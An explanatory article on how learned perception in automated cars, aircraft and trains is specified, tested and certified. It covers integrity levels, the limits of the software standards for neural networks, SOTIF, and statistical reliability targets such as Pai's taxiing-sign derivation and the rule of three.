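# Safety assurance of learning-based perception in automated cars, aircraft, trains and delivery robots

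## What does learned perception do in a vehicle, and what does it mean to approve it?

Learned perception uses software trained on data to turn signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into descriptions of a vehicle's surroundings, such as "person, 40 metres ahead, walking left". The software is usually a neural network, a mathematical function that can have many millions of adjustable numbers. Its behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Any part of a system developed this way is called a learned component. Automated cars and delivery robots use learned components to find people and obstacles, and developers of aircraft and trains want to use them to recognise runways, signals and objects on the line.

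A vehicle can run without a driver and without learned perception. Automatic metros date from the 1980s, and *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, car and rail industries, notes that they contain no machine learning. They need a controlled environment, with infrastructure and trains built for the purpose. An ordinary railway line has level crossings and fallen trees, and a city street is full of people. A driverless vehicle in either place needs some substitute for the driver's eyes, and hand-written programs have never recognised people in pictures nearly as well as trained networks do.

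### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling down a street at 50 km/h, just under 14 metres a second. Forty metres ahead, a woman steps off the kerb three metres to the right of the car's path and walks left at 1.4 metres a second. If neither changes speed or direction, she enters the path after about two seconds, and the car reaches her less than a second later. These figures are invented but ordinary. A typical system handles this situation in six steps.

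1. The sensors measure. A camera delivers, say, ten pictures a second, and a lidar adds a cloud of distance points.
2. Detection takes each picture and puts out a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a score: "person, 0.87". This step is almost always a neural network.
3. Tracking links the detections in successive pictures to one object and estimates its speed. No single picture shows that she is walking left. Many systems use a conventional statistical filter here, others a network.
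4. Prediction extends the track a few seconds ahead: she may keep walking, stop at the edge of the lane or turn back. Simple systems draw a straight line, while more ambitious ones use a network trained on recorded traffic.
5. Planning chooses a path and a speed. This was long the territory of conventional programs, though Delseny and colleagues already expected machine learning to gain ground in it.
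6. A conventional controller turns the planned speed into brake pressure.

Some developers merge the middle steps into one network that turns images into a planned path, so inspectors have fewer intermediate results to check.

Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 metres during the half-second delay in its computers and brakes. It must therefore decide to brake while she is still about 21 metres away, which leaves about 1.4 seconds, or fourteen pictures, to detect her. The whole meeting, with all its pictures, counts as one encounter. If the detector misses her in two of the fourteen pictures, it has probably done no harm, because the tracker bridges the gap. If it misses her in all fourteen, the result is a missed detection, which means that an object that matters for safety is present and the system does not report it in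 time. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a report of an object or danger that is not there. False alarms can also cause harm, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

Engineers can trade missed people against false detections by changing the score the system requires to accept a detection. If the threshold is 0.9, the system misses the woman scored at 0.87. If it is 0.3, the system detects her but also mistakes some lamp posts and posters for people. Changing the threshold doesn't make the network any better at telling people from posters.

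The harm a mistake does also depends on whether a person is there to catch it. Delseny and colleagues describe the car industry's scale of automation, in which the driver stays responsible throughout at levels 1 and 2. At level 3 the vehicle drives itself in certain circumstances, and the driver must take over within a set time when prompted. At level 4 nobody monitors the driving within a specific use, and at level 5 this extends to all uses. In an airliner, the pilot is still the last resort when something abnormal happens, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.

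### How a network learns, and why it can still be wrong

Training starts from a large set of pictures in which people have marked the right answers. Each example is a pair (xᵢ, uᵢ), a picture and its label. The network is a function h with adjustable numbers θ, and a loss function L measures how far its answer lies from the label. An optimisation program then changes θ in small steps to reduce the average loss over all n examples:

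average loss = (1/n) × Σ L(h(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ)

For certified systems, Delseny and colleagues consider training that ends before the vehicle enters service, with the model's parameters θ fixed from then on.

This procedure reduces the average error, so a network that finds 99 of every 100 people does well on this measure even if the one it misses is always a person under an umbrella at dusk. Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error. There may be no setting of θ that reproduces the true relation between pictures and objects (approximation error). The training pictures are only a sample of what the vehicle will meet (estimation or generalisation error). The optimisation may also stop at a setting that is not the best even for that sample (optimisation error). None of these looks like a fault from outside, because the computer runs as designed and returns an answer, sometimes with a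 high score, whether or not the answer is right.

### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers had agreed on their basic terms long before neural networks. The draft text of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for railway signalling electronics, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to an accident, and risk as the combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. For the car above, driving on towards an undetected person is a hazard. It leads to an accident only if she does not jump back and no driver intervenes. The risk depends on how often all this happens and on the speed at impact. The same draft defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". An approved system may therefore still hurt people, because approval means that somebody with the authority to judge found the remaining risk acceptable.

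Validation and verification are also distinct. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aeroplanes, calls for them to validate that their requirements are complete and correct, and to verify that the design meets those requirements. For the requirement "detect every standing adult within 40 metres in daylight", verification checks whether the detector does that. Validation checks whether the requirement itself is right, and this one is not, because it leaves out children, wheelchair users and the night. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a different sense when they call pictures held back from training to compare versions of a network a "validation set".) The established software standards run into difficulty over how far a list of requirements can describe a learned component at all.

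Every such statement holds only under stated conditions. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of places, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which the system is supposed to work. For example, the first version of the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, from 2020, allowed such systems only up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These limits prevent most encounters with people on foot, so the system depends less on a network recognising them. They also require the vehicle to notice when it is about to leave its ODD.

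### Who gives permission, and for what

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes regulations, certification and standards. Regulations are the rules that an acknowledged authority sets for safe design and operation. In certification, an independent body determines that a system complies with those rules. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Many standards are legally voluntary, and the FAA describes its own guidance as one acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one.

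Permission itself comes in different forms, and news reports often run them together.

- Type approval is an authority's approval of a design before the maker may sell it. The maker submits evidence, the authority or a technical service examines it, and every vehicle built to the approved design is then covered. Cars in the European Union follow this route, and large aeroplanes have an equivalent in the type certificate.
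- Under self-certification the maker declares that the vehicle meets the rules and puts it on the market. The authority can test it afterwards and order a recall. The United States treats cars this way.
- Operational authorisation is permission for an operator to run a vehicle or system in a given place and manner. A robotaxi company may need it from a state on top of whatever applies to the car, and an airline needs it on top of the aeroplane's certificate. In rail, CENELEC's draft defines the safety authority itself as the body that authorises the operation of a safety-related system.

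The difference matters for a learned component because its performance depends heavily on where it operates. A detector that works well on the wide, sunny streets of one city may do badly in another city's winter, and approval of the design alone does not establish whether it will work there. Whichever permission they seek, makers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

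### Integrity levels and the numbers attached to them

Each industry has a scale of integrity levels, which set the required rigour according to how bad a failure would be. A brake is therefore held to a higher level than a reading lamp.

In aviation the scale is the development assurance level, or DAL, which runs from E up to A. The manufacturer first works out what would happen if a function were lost or malfunctioned. The FAA sorts these effects into five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic, which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of uninterrupted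 flight. No single failure may cause it, however improbable that failure is. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the billion-hour figure to a target of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute at most a hundredth of that rate.

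The industry standard for cars, ISO 26262, defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. The chip maker Infineon gives the standard's hardware target for ASIL D as below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and another chip maker, Texas Instruments (2020), gives it as at most 10 FIT. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so the two figures agree. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) describes the quantity as a calculated estimate of how often random hardware failures cause a hazard. Engineers calculate it by combining handbook failure rates for resistors, capacitors and chips. The standard also allows a method that does not use this calculation.

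Rail uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. Engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard, divide it among the functions involved and look up each function's level in a table. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) gives the SIL 4 band in the European rail standards as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour.

| Scale (top grade) | Vehicles | Figure associated with the top grade | What the figure refers to | Source |
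|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL (A) | Large aeroplanes | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less | One catastrophic failure condition, averaged over the fleet's life | FAA |
| ASIL (D) | Cars | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal | Infineon, Texas Instruments |
| SIL (4) | Trains and signalling | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | Unsafe failures of one function | Short |

The figures in the table count different events, so they don't show that cars have the laxest standard. More important for a learned component, the calculations leave out systematic failures. They cover random hardware failures, such as a resistor wearing out, which happen at measured rates. A mistake in a program is a systematic failure. It is present from the first day, causes a failure only when a particular situation triggers it, and has no rate listed in a handbook. According to Texas Instruments, numerical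 targets govern random hardware failures, and rigorous development processes govern systematic ones. If a network overlooks a pedestrian while its hardware is working correctly, the error therefore adds nothing to the calculated ASIL D figure. The rail standards, as Short quotes them, also keep systematic failures out of the calculation. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it asks for disciplined development instead and uses figures to supplement engineering judgement.

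In Short's account of rail, the belief that software built to the top grade fails as rarely as the table suggests was expert opinion. To test it against experience, he used manufacturers' data sheets and deployment statistics to estimate about 710 million hours of service for four kinds of electronic interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting train routes) and for train-borne control units. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment, but cautiously assumed one, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. The SIL 4 band, however, refers to unsafe failures, most of which hurt nobody and never reach the public record. To estimate how many occur per accident, Short looked at a comparable event, trains passing signals at danger in Britain, where there were about 500 potentially dangerous cases for each accident. If there are 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per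 accident, the record supports a rate no lower than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is between ten and a thousand times the band.

The equipment may be better than this estimate suggests, because the estimate is a cautious upper limit, rests on an analogy, and leaves out many systems for which Short lacked data. When he includes plausible guesses for some of them, he gets 10⁻⁸, the edge of the band, but he calls this a conjecture. He also cites one analysis of American aviation databases that suggests failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour for critical avionics software, and adds that such studies are hard to find. So counting failures has not confirmed the figures in the table, even for conventional software with decades of service. Confidence in that software came from how people built and checked it.

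## Why do the established software standards not fit a learned component?

Each industry has standards for building and checking its safety software. Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, which both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Car makers follow part 6 of ISO 26262. European railways are moving from EN 50128 to EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which also replaces a separate standard for software on board trains. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), cancels the national version of EN 50128 from 30 October 2026.

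### The chain from requirement to test

The standards differ in detail but follow the same sequence of steps. A hypothetical example is a train function that must keep the doors locked above 5 km/h.

1. Engineers write down what the software must do, check that the list is complete, and refine it until a programmer can write the code without making further decisions about behaviour. Here that might be: read the speed ten times a second, and hold the lock on if the speed exceeds 5 km/h or the reading is missing.
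2. They record which code implements which requirement. The record shows that nobody forgot a requirement and that no code is there without a reason.
3. A reviewer reads the code and compares it with the requirement.
4. Testers derive tests from the requirements, such as speeds of 4, 5 and 6 km/h and a broken sensor. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

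Higher integrity levels require tests to exercise more of the code. Under DO-178C, tests at DAL C must run every statement. At DAL B they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at DAL A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 and the railway standards contain comparable measures. In their summary of ISO 26262, Delseny and colleagues stress refining general requirements into detailed ones, tracing the links between them and testing at each level.

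All of this assumes that people decide the behaviour before they write the program. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from helicopter and avionics makers, write that under the aviation standards people specify the behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with deterministic tests. None of these steps works as intended for a trained network.

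### Specifying a pedestrian

Engineers can write a testable top-level requirement for a pedestrian detector, such as "In daylight, report every person in the car's path before the car comes within 21 metres of them." They struggle to write the more detailed requirements below it, which would have to describe a person in terms that a programmer could turn into code.

Delseny and colleagues try to define a pedestrian using a dictionary. Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out wheelchair users. Using "person" instead includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and looking up further synonyms never leads to anything a camera measures. Any definition in ordinary language has this weakness. It matters little for the door lock, because a sensor measures speed as a number. A picture, however, is several million brightness values, and no short phrase connects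 them with the word "human". Somebody would also have to decide borderline cases, such as whether to count a leg behind a parked van, a reflection in a shop window, or a child on her father's shoulders.

Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data, which take the place of written rules, form part of the specification and in some cases are the only way to specify the function. The data should therefore be correct, complete and consistent, as the standards demand of written requirements. If one group of annotators labels a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another labels her as a cyclist, the specification is inconsistent, and no reviewer will notice by reading a document. If the pictures contain no wheelchair users, the specification is incomplete, but the network will still return some answer when it meets one. If nearly every pedestrian in the pictures stands on a zebra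 crossing, the network may learn to rely on the stripes, even though nobody required it to.

Small differences in how people label images may noticeably affect a network's measured accuracy. Delseny and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of leading recognition networks fell by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet images. The researchers could not explain the drop by sampling error or by overfitting to the old test sets, and suspected slight variations in how people had annotated the images. If they are right, two teams working from the same written instructions can produce noticeably different specifications.

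### Tracing and reading a network

A reviewer can point to the line in the door lock's code that compares the speed with 5, but a network has no such line for wheelchairs. What it has learned about them is spread over a large share of its weights (the numbers adjusted in training), which it also uses to recognise everything else. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that requirements can be linked directly to weights. Engineers can still trace a finished network back to the data and the training run that produced it, which helps them reproduce a fault but doesn't show which requirement a given weight helps meet.

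Losing traceability also makes changes harder to check. When a programmer corrects the door-lock software, testers can use the trace record to find which functions to test again. Retraining a detector on extra pictures of wheelchairs may alter every weight, so nobody can tell from the change alone whether the detector still recognises children as well as before.

Interviews suggest that car developers already struggle to keep written requirements in line with what learned components do. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers about perception work in the Swedish car industry. Frequent retraining and new sensors changed the systems' behaviour faster than anyone updated the documents, and a backlog of checks on new versions built up. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common this is,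 but the practice they describe is quite different from the one ISO 26262 assumes.

Code review does not help either. A reviewer who reads the program that runs the network learns nothing about how it detects pedestrians, because the weights determine that behaviour. Some learned models are readable. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, so an engineer can turn the trained tree into a full set of detailed requirements. But they also note that even large combinations of such trees perform poorly on images.

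### Full coverage from one picture

The mismatch is easiest to see in the coverage measurement. Stripped to its core, the program that runs a simple neural network looks like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit j in the layer:
        s = bias[j]
        for each input i:
            s = s + weight[j][i] * x[i]
        out[j] = max(0, s)
    x = out
```

Every unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. A practical detector also has other operations and some conventional code that turns the last layer's numbers into boxes and scores, but most of its computation is this simple arithmetic.

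Running this code on one picture executes every line, so statement coverage is 100%. The only decision is in the maximum function, which either keeps s or replaces it with zero. Among many thousands of units, some sums will almost certainly be positive and some negative, so the same picture produces both outcomes. Because the decision contains just one condition, the picture also satisfies the DAL A criterion for this code. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise point out that one test case can give full coverage.

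Even an entirely black picture would probably give complete coverage. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers leaves the code unchanged and the coverage complete, but the detector no longer recognises anything. An unexecuted line in the door-lock program reveals an untested behaviour because different behaviours are in different lines, whereas all the network's behaviours share the same few lines.

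Testers of conventional software also save effort by dividing the inputs into classes that the program treats alike, for instance all speeds from 0 to 5 km/h, and testing one or two values from each class plus the boundaries. This method fails here because, according to Delseny and colleagues, such classes are extremely difficult to define when the input is a set of pixels. They describe a proposed substitute, neuron coverage, which counts how many units respond strongly to at least one test picture. This measure does depend on the weights, and its inventors consider it more useful than code coverage. But a high count doesn't establish that the responses were correct, and Delseny and colleagues list finding suitable coverage measures as an open problem.

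Each test also needs a correct answer to compare the output with. For the door lock, that answer follows from the requirement. For a street scene, a person has to label the picture, or a simulator has to generate both the picture and its label. If a simulator is used, somebody must also show that the simulated street resembles a real one. Labelling real pictures automatically would itself require machine learning.

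### Dangerous without a fault

Even perfect compliance with ISO 26262 would leave some hazards unaddressed, because the standard deals with malfunctions. A detector that always misses a person under an umbrella at dusk has no broken part or incorrect line of code. Safety engineers call this kind of dangerous limit a performance insufficiency.

Delseny and colleagues recount that members of the car industry recognised the gap while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. A separate working group produced a preliminary specification on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, in 2019, and the full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022. The standard covers performance insufficiencies, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse by drivers. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), which reviews 51 research papers,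 describes how the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a woman crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, as the test drivers have found |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual vehicle that nobody foresaw, and that the car handles well | Area 3: a person carrying a large mirror, before anyone has thought of it |

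Engineers work on area 2, the known dangerous scenarios, and area 3, the unknown ones. For a known hazard, they can improve the sensors, add a different kind of sensor or narrow the operational design domain, for instance by disabling the function in low sun. To find unknown hazards, they analyse the function and run simulations and test drives. Each dangerous scenario they discover moves from area 3 to area 2, where they can treat it. They can't list the scenarios that remain in area 3 because those are by definition unknown.

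Engineers need a criterion for when to stop searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. The 2019 text called for reducing these scenarios "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". Its annex on automatic emergency braking gave a more concrete method. Engineers estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the braking system, require that the hazardous event be rarer than that, and calculate from this how many kilometres of driving data they must collect. The next section covers the statistical question of whether such mileage is attainable for the rarest events.

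Four engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm worked through a case that shows how far the two car standards can diverge (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). They examined a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain motorways while remaining responsible for the driving. A learned component judges whether the road qualifies. If it accepts an unsuitable road, the function allows hands-free driving where it shouldn't.

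ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its severity, by how often the situation arises (exposure) and by how well the driver can control it. The engineers rated severity at 2 out of 3, meaning serious injuries that the victim will probably survive, and controllability also at 2 out of 3. Largely because the driver stays in charge, they arrived at the lowest class, "quality management", which has no ASIL and so none of the special safety requirements that come with one. By their account, ISO 21448 requires a developer with the same ratings to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. They then assumed for the example that the risk was too high, and derived a requirement for several different ways of sensing whether the road qualifies. The case shows that a developer who looks only at the ASIL may overlook a learned component that can hurt somebody, though it doesn't establish that any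 real product is dangerous.

### Two lists of open problems

By 2021, both the aviation standards bodies and a wider industry group had concluded that their existing documents were inadequate for learned components. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), written jointly by SAE International and the European body EUROCAE, compares current aviation standards for software, hardware and whole systems with the way engineers develop machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns in the report, the first of which is that data take the place of requirements and explicit design. Gaps in those data can cause unintended behaviour, which conventional checks are poor at finding. Designers and users may be unable to explain an output. The conventional parts of an aircraft must also work with a component whose performance engineers can describe only in probabilities.

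The DEEL workgroup, which includes Delseny and colleagues, reached a similar list by a different method. Its members asked which properties a learned component would need for certification, then looked for the obstacles to each, and arrived at seven challenges.

| Challenge | A question the workgroup left open |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How does the error rate on a dataset relate to the error rate in operation? |
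| Resilience | How can the whole system stay safe when the network is wrong? |
| Specifiability | How can engineers identify behaviour that training has added, and accept or reject it? |
| Data quality and representativeness | How can one prove that a dataset represents the operational design domain? |
| Explainability | How much explanation does certification need, and when is an explanation good enough? |
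| Robustness | How can one measure whether two pictures are similar, and detect abnormal ones? |
| Verifiability | When may testing stop, and can mathematical proofs reach networks of useful size? |

The two groups of engineers describe the challenge of probabilistic assessment differently. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic and argue that software standards therefore don't apply to them, because those standards consider only systematic faults. Bezzecchi and colleagues maintain that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Both descriptions can be true. Once its weights are fixed, a network normally gives the same answer to the same picture, like any program. The randomness comes from which pictures happened to be in the training set and which scenes the vehicle happens to meet.

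More recent work has reorganised these problems more than it has solved them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the same difficulties in current aviation projects, with requirements, tracing, coverage and behaviour outside the training data. They add a problem that the DEEL paper mentions only briefly. Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small onboard one, and the converted version may behave slightly differently. Standards committees have begun to turn these questions into procedures, in ISO/PAS 8800 for cars and in a joint European and American draft for aviation. The group writing the aviation draft has agreed on guidance for DAL C and D but not for the two highest levels.

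### When the network drives as well

Everything above assumes that the network outputs a list of objects. An end-to-end driving system, in which one network performs all the steps from image to path, may not produce such a list. Engineers then cannot directly check the requirement "Report every person before the car comes within 21 metres", because they can observe only whether the car slows down.

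This weakens several checks. With a separate detector, testers can replay labelled recordings and count the people it misses. A driving network's decisions change what the camera sees next, because a car that brakes early meets a different scene from one that does not. Recordings are therefore of limited use, and testers need a simulator or a road. If the car fails to stop, investigators find it harder to tell whether the network overlooked the woman, misjudged her speed or weighed the risk badly. If the car does stop, that does not show that the network detected her, because it may have reacted to the vehicle in front. If developers train the network on recordings of human driving, the drivers' behaviour, including their bad habits, becomes the implicit specification.

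Developers can have the network output a list of objects alongside its path. Inspectors can check the list, but a correct list doesn't guarantee a sensible path unless the design forces the path to depend on it. A fair argument for the merged design is that some missed detections are harmless, so testing the final behaviour is a better measure of what people care about, which is avoiding collisions. However, engineers must then gather nearly all their evidence from complete drives, where dangerous moments are rare. Participants in Saeeda and Abraham's interviews described the move towards end-to-end designs as under way, and said the architecture often changed before anyone revised the formal requirements, which left old requirements in force that contradicted the new design.

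### Keeping the standards and adding to them

Many engineers would rather extend the standards than replace them, and their position has some merit. The program that executes a network is ordinary software with ordinary faults, such as an overflow or a wrongly copied weight, and Delseny and colleagues accept that existing standards can govern it. On this view, the network is another item in the system, but it is defined by data instead of requirements and so needs extra objectives for the data, the training and the resulting model. The draft aviation standard takes this approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer for machine learning between the system and the software.

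Certifiers have also dealt with partly opaque or data-dependent components before. Aircraft navigation uses Kalman filters, which estimate a position statistically from noisy measurements, and checking the implementation is not enough to prove that the estimate is good. Delseny and colleagues explain that a dedicated standard therefore prescribes the type and number of tests, based on precise knowledge of satellite errors and the atmosphere. Modern processors are too complex for an aircraft maker to inspect fully, so authorities consider their long service in many devices and the falling number of known defects. Neither precedent transfers easily to learned perception, because nobody has an error model for streets comparable to the one for satellite signals, and a pedestrian detector built for one car has no record in millions of other products.

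The best practical evidence for the extension approach is an advisory function from Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the Bezzecchi paper's three authors. The function suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computation. The FAA approved a way of showing compliance for it under existing processes after Collins submitted its design, training data and test results. The function is at DAL D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Just as important, the network imitates an existing calculation, so engineers can compute what its output should be. The same is true of a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft that Delseny and colleagues discuss, which compresses two gigabytes of existing tables into three megabytes. Those tables serve as the network's specification, but no such table exists for detecting pedestrians.

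Railways have so far kept their software standard by keeping neural networks out of its most demanding parts. Delseny and colleagues report that EN 50128 accepted artificial intelligence only at SIL 0, the grade below the four safety levels, and advised against it above that. EN 50716 lists machine learning among its architecture techniques and makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest grade, now called Basic Integrity. This entry appears in a proposal for an amendment that EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, and its British counterpart, BSI, both published. The resulting draft, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance, much of it about using AI as a tool for writing software, but no new technical requirements.

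How much the existing standards help depends on how often the trained network errs. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the network's error rate with the risk that the system may carry. If the error rate is far below that risk, engineering mistakes dominate and the standards are enough. If the two are similar, developers must control both network errors and engineering mistakes. If the error rate is far above that risk, following the standards more strictly will not make the system safe, and something independent of the network has to catch its errors.

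## How reliable must perception be, and can tests or proofs show it?

Comparing a network's error rate with the vehicle's acceptable risk requires a number for each. The acceptable risk is easier to specify because it follows from a decision about the whole vehicle.

### From a target for the car to a target for the detector

ISO 21448 lets the developer choose how to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the usual options. A developer may argue that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as safe as a comparable existing system, that the risk cannot reasonably be reduced further, or that the system adds little to the ordinary death rate. Each argument needs a benchmark figure. In the standard's emergency-braking example, the benchmark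 is the distance that all vehicles cover in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions that year. The developer can apply a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

Suppose a similar exercise for pedestrians allows at most 10⁻⁷ harmful missed detections per hour of driving. Suppose also that the car has 10 relevant encounters per hour, meaning people it would hit if it did not react, and that the other safeguards (a second sensor, or the pedestrian jumping back) fail in 1 case out of 10. All three numbers are illustrative. They are connected by a simple product:

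harmful misses per hour = encounters per hour × miss probability per encounter × probability that the other safeguards fail

10⁻⁷ = 10 × p × 0.1, so p = 10⁻⁷

The detector may therefore miss at most one person in ten million encounters. The hourly figure and the figure per encounter are equal here only because 10 times 0.1 is 1. In a crowded city centre with 100 relevant encounters an hour, p would have to be 10⁻⁸. On a motorway with one such encounter in 100 hours, 10⁻⁴ would be enough. Restricting the operational design domain to such motorways can thus relax the requirement a thousandfold without changing the network.

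The 1 in 10 figure for the safeguards is probably the weakest input. It has to hold in the encounters that the detector misses, and fog that hides a person from the camera may also hide her from the other sensors.

### Missing a picture and missing a person

Developers usually measure a detector's performance picture by picture, while the target above applies to whole encounters. How the two relate depends on how correlated the misses are. Suppose an encounter lasts ten pictures and the detector misses a person in any one picture with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing her in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a thousand times better than the target. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds her in every picture or in none, the probability is 0.1, which is a million times worse than the target.

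Real detectors lie between these extremes, because the same umbrella and bad light are present in all ten pictures. A small mixture of the two is enough to push the miss probability above the target. For example, a detector might fail to recognise the person in every picture of one encounter out of 1,000, and miss each picture independently with probability 0.1 in the other 999. Its average miss rate per picture would rise only from 0.1 to 0.1009, which would be easy to overlook in a test report, but its miss probability per encounter would be about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the target.

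Engineers therefore cannot tell from average accuracy on a benchmark, a public collection of labelled pictures, whether they have met the target. Most benchmarks consist largely of separate pictures, so they contain no encounters to count. A distant person on the pavement usually counts as much as one in front of the bumper. Common scores also combine misses and false detections in one figure, so a detector's score can improve while it misses more people. Even a perfect result on 10,000 people could not rule out a miss rate of 3 in 10,000.

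### A worked derivation for a taxiing aircraft

Pai (2025) carries out this step in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each picture. A simple rule then confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of 12 successive pictures. The number 12 depends on the time available to confirm the sign. At a maximum taxi speed of 30 knots (about 15 metres a second), a detection distance of 85 metres leaves a little over a second, after allowing for three seconds of pilot reaction time and firm braking.

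The pilots also look out for signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a malfunction of the warning as minor and allows it a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers then divide this allowance among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into combinations of causes. The learned component is allowed a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because an average flight passes two such signs, this is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

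From this figure Pai works down to the single picture. If the network misses the sign in each picture independently with probability p, and the rule requires at least 6 detections out of 12, the warning fails when there are 7 or more misses:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i pictures are misses. The sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at p = 0.1 and reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at about p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per picture. An earlier analysis of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues used a different distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19.

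The derivation also gives a size for the test set. The measured miss rate should lie close enough to the true one that a network measured at 0.1 is not really above 0.124. Pai asks for a tolerance ε of 0.012, half of that gap, and accepts a probability δ of 0.001 that the measurement is further off. A general bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 26,400

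Pai acknowledges that successive pictures from a moving aircraft are not independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the network with realistic, correlated sequences. This distinction is fair, but it means that the per-picture figure shows little by itself. A network with fully correlated misses could meet the per-picture requirement of 0.1 and still overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance. Safety therefore depends on the requirement per taxi operation, which engineers have to test on complete approaches to a sign. Pai also assumes a working camera and no similar-looking signs nearby, and calls the present requirements too optimistic because they leave out false detections.

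### The rule of three

A test without a single failure still leaves some doubt about the failure rate, and the amount is easy to calculate. If the true miss probability is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, when n trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the rate were higher than this bound, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. This does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough.

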